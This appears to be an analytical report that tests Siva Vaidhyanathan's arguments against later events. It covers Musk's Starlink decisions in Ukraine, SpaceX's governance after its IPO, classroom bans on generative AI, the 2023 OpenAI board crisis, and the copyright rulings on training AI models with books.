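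Vaidhyanathan, writing three months later, avoided the original error. He said that Musk "refused to extend" service into occupied territory, which agrees with the corrected account. But the corrections weaken his claim that Musk acted from "personal caprice", since a standing policy is less capricious than an order given in the middle of an attack. Musk also said he refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war," as Fortune (2023) reported. Vaidhyanathan calls the refusal a de facto acceptance of Russia's claims to Crimea and the Donbas, but someone could fear escalation without accepting those claims. His basic complaint still holds, because a businessman made a military decision for a country at war and the Ukrainians planning the attack didn't know about it.

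Better evidence for his argument came in July 2025, when Reuters reported on a different episode from September 2022. Three people familiar with the order said Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake, according to Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Troops lost communications, drones lost their connections, and artillery units struggled to find targets. A Ukrainian military official told Reuters that, as a result, troops failed to encircle Russian forces at the town of Beryslav. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* notes that Ukraine eventually retook both Beryslav and Kherson. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*.

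If Reuters is right, Musk cut off a service that soldiers were using in battle near Kherson, which is roughly what Isaacson had mistakenly said he did in Crimea. That would show that Musk could affect a military operation. It gives less support to Vaidhyanathan's stronger claim, that Musk can "shape the outcome of a major war," because the offensive succeeded anyway.

### Would shareholders restrain him?

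Vaidhyanathan blames much of the danger on private ownership. SpaceX's shares didn't trade on a stock exchange at the time. He argues that the head of a listed company has to answer to regulators and shareholders. Pension funds and university endowments can press managers about environmental damage or harm to democracy, and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, look for dubious accounting. His best example is Tesla, Musk's only listed company at the time, where Musk nearly lost his position after tweeting a false threat to take the company private.

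Vaidhyanathan also names Mark Zuckerberg as an executive whom shareholders discipline, but Zuckerberg is a poor example. He holds about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, according to Al Jazeera's *Why the SpaceX IPO is the talk of Wall Street and beyond*, so other shareholders can complain or sell but can't outvote him. Any influence they do have may not be the kind Vaidhyanathan wants. In 2018, Vaidhyanathan said that Zuckerberg's duty to shareholders kept him from willingly breaking up Facebook.

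SpaceX now offers a more direct test because it is no longer privately held. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) covers its first results as a listed company, published in August 2026. But the people who bought its shares got little power over it. In its June filing, SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4 percent of the votes after the sale, mostly through a class of shares that carry ten votes each, while shares sold to the public carry one.

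Tully (2026), in *'It's crazy'*, explains how SpaceX's rules make it hard to challenge Musk. Only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him, and he controls those votes. Shareholders with a claim against the company must generally accept binding arbitration and cannot bring a class action. To sue directors on the company's behalf, a shareholder needs 3 percent of the stock, worth about $45 billion at the valuation SpaceX expected.

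Pension funds behaved much as Vaidhyanathan says they do. On May 13, before SpaceX had published its plans, California's public employees' fund and the financial officers of New York City and New York State wrote to Musk to object to the rules. Tully found all of those rules in the document SpaceX filed a week later. In June the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members manage about $5.2 trillion, asked SpaceX in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) to give every share one vote, or at least to set a date when the unequal votes would end.

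Because SpaceX is now listed, it publishes its revenue, losses and subscriber numbers every quarter, and investors can push down its share price. Fortune reported that by early August the shares had fallen by about half from their peak. The fall cost Musk a great deal of money but didn't reduce his voting power. Whether anyone can outvote the founder therefore seems to matter more than whether the company is listed. Regulators' power over SpaceX doesn't depend entirely on the listing either, since the company needed government licenses for its launches and satellites when it was private.

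### Nationalization

Vaidhyanathan says it is too late to create internet service as a public utility from the start. He proposes a serious effort to work out the costs and benefits of nationalizing satellite services like Starlink. He concedes that a "slapdash or jingoistic" version could extend the American dominance that helped Musk rise. He nevertheless concludes that "we no longer have a choice," which is odd because he has just called for weighing the costs and benefits. Jacobin's *We Should Immediately Nationalize SpaceX and Starlink* (2025) called for nationalization without weighing them, during a public quarrel between Musk and Donald Trump.

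The danger he concedes now looks larger. Verfassungsblog's *Starlink, the Cloud, and Corporate Dependency* (2025) describes leaked State Department documents in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio pushed officials to seek regulatory approval for satellite services during trade talks, often naming Starlink. Lesotho granted its first satellite internet license to Starlink after Trump put 50 percent tariffs on the country. If the US government uses a private Starlink this way, it could use a nationalized one more easily, and a president could order a shutdown directly. Ukrainians and Basotho can't vote in American elections, so nationalization might only change which American they depend on. The Verfassungsblog article suggests that making corporations more democratic may be a better answer than stronger state oversight alone.

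Nationalization also depends on the government being independent of the billionaires it would restrain. Vaidhyanathan had reasons to doubt this in 2023. He wrote that nearly all of Trump's leading funders and advisers had come from private capital. He also thought Musk shared the investor Peter Thiel's preference for monopoly and resented the idea that workers, investors or the public should have a say in his companies. In 2025 Musk joined the government and led its cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency, which he later called only "somewhat successful" (Barrow 2025, *Elon Musk admits DOGE was only 'somewhat successful'*). Atal and Drezner, with other scholars, have since argued more broadly that technology billionaires gain power over states by combining control of infrastructure, political institutions and ideas.

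Taking over SpaceX would also be expensive, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes and SpaceX expected a market value of around $1.5 trillion. Starlink alone would cost less, but the government would still depend on Musk to keep the network running, because its satellites wear out within several years and SpaceX's rockets launch the replacements.

Attaching conditions to public money is a cheaper way to get some control. According to Community Networks' *Starlink Demands Less Oversight As It Receives Hundreds Of Millions*, the company stands to receive at least $733 million from a federal broadband program while asking states for less oversight. States could insist on more oversight as a condition of payment. But governments have less leverage than they once did. Vaidhyanathan wrote that most of SpaceX's revenue came from public contracts. *SpaceX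 posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that AI brought in $7.6 billion of the company's $14.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, helped by leases of computing power. A government that pays for Starlink in a war zone could still demand a contract that forbids cutting coverage without notice, which would address the Kherson case more directly than a change of owner.

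## Generative AI, OpenAI and the use of copyrighted work

Vaidhyanathan's December 2023 article on Starlink mentioned Musk's AI company, xAI, only briefly. He called it and Neuralink, which develops brain implants, "moonshot vanity projects" that were unlikely to become viable businesses soon, if ever. At the time, xAI was less than a year old and had just released its first chatbot, Grok.

That forecast has held up poorly. AI now brings in more than half the revenue of SpaceX, which owns xAI, although some of that comes from leasing out computing power, a different business from making a good chatbot. An article summarized alongside Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* argues that Musk would not have made a deal with Anthropic, a rival AI company, "if he were ahead". So Vaidhyanathan's doubts about xAI's models may have been partly justified, but he was wrong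 about whether Musk could build a large AI business. The mistake matters because he was writing about the sources of Musk's power, and he dismissed a business that now earns SpaceX more than Starlink does.

His remark was only about xAI, though. Someone could have expected a great deal from generative AI and still doubted xAI because it started well behind OpenAI and Google.

### ChatGPT in the classroom

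Vaidhyanathan's *Guardian* columns, including one from May 2023 on students and ChatGPT, were not available for this report. His course documents include some of what he told students.

In *Course Syllabus*, written for his spring 2024 introductory media studies course, Vaidhyanathan banned generative AI on all assignments and promised to report violations to the university's Honor Committee. He warned students that the tools often learn from limited data that may be out of date. He also warned that using them may lead to plagiarism or infringement, because they learn from existing work, some of it under copyright. His third warning was that they are designed to produce something that seems human, which is different from producing something accurate. The same paragraph appears in later versions of the syllabus and reads like standard university wording, so it is better evidence of his rule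 than of his reasoning.

Vaidhyanathan banned students from using generative AI tools but taught them about the subject. The spring course included Meredith Broussard's *More Than a Glitch*, a book about bias in technology; *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI assistant; and videos on how language models work. His *Course Syllabus* for the fall listed three case studies, on a TikTok ban, limits on children's phones, and the effect of ChatGPT on reading, writing, learning and working.

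The ban depended heavily on students' honesty. In the spring, 80 of the 200 points came from short responses that students wrote by hand in class. The other 120 came from online multiple-choice exams that they took on their own time, with little but a time limit and the honor code to stop them from using ChatGPT. In the fall, handwritten work counted for only 40 points, while essay exams that students wrote on their own time counted for 100. ChatGPT writes essays easily, so the ban was easier to break in the fall.

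Heny and Pennock (2023) report in *Generative AI has Arrived* that 42 percent of the 504 students who answered a survey at his university had used AI for coursework in some way by the middle of spring 2023. The question covered any use at all, so the figure isn't a cheating rate. *From caution to adoption* examines a small private university where the share of courses with a blanket ban on AI fell from 57 to 23 percent between fall 2023 and fall 2025, while the number that required students to use it rose more than fivefold. This doesn't show that the bans were a mistake. A teacher who assigns an essay so that students will practice forming an argument has a reason to ban a tool that forms it for them, and the reason gets stronger as the tool improves.

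Some of Vaidhyanathan's warnings have held up better than others. Chatbots now search the web, so old training data is less of a problem. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, so the claim that the tools are designed only to seem human is out of date. But the models still produce false statements that sound confident, and students who rely on them have to catch the errors. The copyright warning concerns what a student might hand in and does not address whether a company may train a model on copyrighted books.

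### The crisis at OpenAI

There is no known statement by Vaidhyanathan on OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, or existential risk (the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control), though his podcast and interviews may contain one. OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is still a useful test of his argument about Google and Facebook that the public should not rely on companies to restrain themselves.

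OpenAI began as a nonprofit. AI research needs enormous computing power, so Altman and others added a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of it. On November 17 the board fired Altman, accusing him of a lack of candor without explaining what it meant. Microsoft, which had signed a $13 billion investment deal with OpenAI, announced that it was hiring him, and more than 700 employees threatened to quit unless he returned. Within days he was chief executive again and three of the board members who had removed him had left, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023).

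OpenAI's board had far more formal power than Facebook's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on a post but can't fire anyone. OpenAI's board still lost, because the staff and the main investor could take the business elsewhere. Employees wrote that the board had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be "consistent with" its mission. A board with a duty to that mission may have to do things that almost all the company's employees and investors will oppose.

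The episode somewhat supports the case for binding law instead, since employees can't get rid of a law by threatening to resign. But the board also handled the firing poorly, and it might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had explained its reasons. Altman's victory was also incomplete at first, because he lost his seat on the board and the new directors agreed to investigate what had happened. He got the seat back in March 2024.

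Columbia Journalism Review also describes a dispute about AI hype, meaning claims about AI that go beyond the evidence and serve those who sell or finance it. Some critics say that talk of catastrophe helps companies such as Microsoft and Google because it implies that only a few large firms should build such a dangerous technology, which could lead governments to write rules that keep smaller competitors out. Vaidhyanathan has made similar complaints about Google and Facebook, but there is no evidence that he agrees or disagrees with these critics.

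Self-interest can't explain all the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, said he left Google so he could speak about the danger. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers who disagree with the warnings, worked for Meta, which had its own commercial reasons to want light regulation. An executive's financial interest can't show whether a claim about extinction is true, but it is a good reason to check the claim against people who don't share that interest.

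### The case for thin copyright

In *Copyrights and Copywrongs* (2001), Vaidhyanathan argues for "thin" copyright protection, which gives authors enough control to make writing worthwhile but leaves other people plenty of room to quote, parody and build on their work. The US Constitution lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights for limited times in order to promote learning. He sees copyright as a bargain in which authors get a temporary monopoly and the public gets new work that everyone can eventually use freely.

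He thinks the phrase "intellectual property" has helped spoil the bargain. People tend to think of property as permanent and of anyone who uses it without permission as a thief, so longer or broader copyright starts to seem fair. The first federal copyright law, in 1790, gave authors 14 years of protection, renewable for another 14. Since 1998, protection has generally lasted for the author's life plus 70 years.

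Much of Vaidhyanathan's evidence comes from American music. Blues musicians reworked one another's lines and melodies, and early hip-hop producers built tracks from pieces of older records. After a court ruled against the rapper Biz Markie in 1991, sampling without a license became very risky. Vaidhyanathan thinks strict enforcement made the music worse. But he also discusses Willie Dixon, the blues songwriter who sued Led Zeppelin over "Whole Lotta Love". Dixon had drawn on a shared tradition too, yet it is hard to believe that a rich rock band needed more freedom to borrow from him. A rule that lets everyone copy helps people with the money to exploit what they copy, as well as people with little money.

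### Google's book scanning

In 2004 Google began scanning the collections of several large libraries. It copied whole books, including millions still under copyright, without asking the owners. For the copyrighted books, it showed searchers only short snippets. Authors and publishers sued in 2005. Google relied on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of the work the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

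Vaidhyanathan advocated thin copyright, but he criticized Google's book-scanning project in a 2007 article in the *UC Davis Law Review*, "The Googlization of Everything and the Future of Copyright". He thought fair use was too unpredictable to support a project this large, since judges decide it case by case, and a defeat for Google might narrow the doctrine for teachers, critics and artists too. He also objected to Google changing the default for books. Anyone who wants to copy a printed book normally has to ask first, but Google wanted to treat books like web pages, which search engines copy unless the owner opts out. He preferred that libraries do the scanning, partly because they have duties to protect readers' privacy and ensure preservation, while a company can drop such commitments.

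The legal danger he warned about, that Google's gamble would narrow fair use, didn't materialize. In October 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held, in *Authors Guild v. Google*, that the scanning and the snippets were fair use. Judge Pierre Leval wrote that the case "tests the boundaries of fair use," but that a search tool serves a very different purpose from a book and doesn't replace it. Google showed only a few snippets for any search and permanently blocked parts of each book, so even after weeks of searching, the plaintiffs' researchers could recover no more than 16 percent of a text. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016, and the ruling became one of the best precedents for later defendants.

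Vaidhyanathan had warned of a risk, and Google's success doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking. But his fear that everyone else would suffer for Google's ambition was wrong in this case. Libraries benefited by receiving copies of the scans, which many of them pooled in HathiTrust, a shared digital library that the same appeals court had protected in 2014. This falls short of the public project he wanted, because Google chose to do the scanning and paid for most of it, but it gave research libraries much of what he thought they should have.

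His concern about private power fared better. Google and the authors had negotiated a settlement that would have let Google sell access to millions of out-of-print books. Judge Denny Chin rejected it in 2011, partly because it would have rewarded Google for copying without permission and given it a large advantage over competitors. The 2015 fair use ruling offered no such protection, because the four fair use factors don't include whether a public institution would have been a better custodian.

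### Training AI on books

Vaidhyanathan has not, on the available record, applied these arguments to AI training, so what follows is inferred from his earlier work. His case for thin copyright favors allowing such training. Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves facts, ideas and style free to use, and a model that learns how dialogue works from a million novels has learned something no novelist owns. His criticism of Google counts against allowing it, because a few wealthy companies have again copied whole libraries without asking, left the owners to object, and kept the result under private control. An illustrator whose work has helped train an image generator would also recognize Willie Dixon's complaint about Led Zeppelin.

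Three federal trial judges reached important decisions on training in 2025, and their reasoning differed considerably.

In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in Delaware against Ross Intelligence, which had trained its legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes. Westlaw is a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, and its headnotes are short summaries, written by its editors, of the points of law in a case. Bibas rejected the fair use defense mainly because Ross meant to compete with Westlaw. He noted that Ross's tool wasn't generative AI. Ross appealed the ruling.

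In the other two cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over the use of their books to train chatbots. Rozenshtein and Samuelson (2025) discuss how different courts are treating these cases on the legal podcast *Scaling Laws*. In June, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco held that Anthropic's training was fair use. He called it highly transformative, meaning it put the books to a new purpose, and compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schoolchildren learn to write by reading. The authors had not claimed that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave users copies of their books. Alsup also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, cut off the bindings and scan them. But the company had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library, which he held was not fair use. In September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the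 case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same court, ruled for Meta but said this was because the 13 authors had presented the wrong arguments and too little evidence. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with new books that compete with the originals, even if none of them copies a sentence. Lawyers call this "market dilution". He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because a model can produce countless competing books very quickly and a child can't.

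An advocate of thin copyright should be uneasy about Chhabria's theory of market dilution. Novelists have never been able to sue rivals for writing more romances or writing them faster, so long as the rivals didn't copy protected expression, but his theory would count that kind of competition against a defendant. Warnings of ruin have also been wrong before. In a keynote on AI and copyright, Samuelson (2025) recalls that in 1982 David Ladd, then head of the US Copyright Office, predicted devastating effects from photocopiers, home taping and video recorders. She attributes this to the assumption that a large number of copies must harm the market, and sees a similar assumption in the AI cases. Two years after Ladd's warning, the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programs at home, and film studios went on to earn a great deal from videocassettes.

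The comparison works well against the idea that copying is harmful in itself, but less well against Chhabria's argument, because a video recorder couldn't make a new program. If AI-written novels reduce human novelists' earnings, the harm is real whether or not copyright is the right remedy, and courts will need sales figures to measure it.

By the end of 2025, no ruling had addressed both halves of Vaidhyanathan's concern. Alsup's approach lets companies train on books they have bought, which favors those that can afford to buy and scan millions. Requiring a license for every book would bring some authors income but might give the richest companies an even larger advantage, since a university or a small firm would struggle to pay for enough licenses. Vaidhyanathan's Human Knowledge Project could help researchers and small companies if they could train models on the books it scanned. Congress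 would still have to decide whether living authors should be paid when the project included their books, and the book publishers who sued Google would presumably want a say in that decision.
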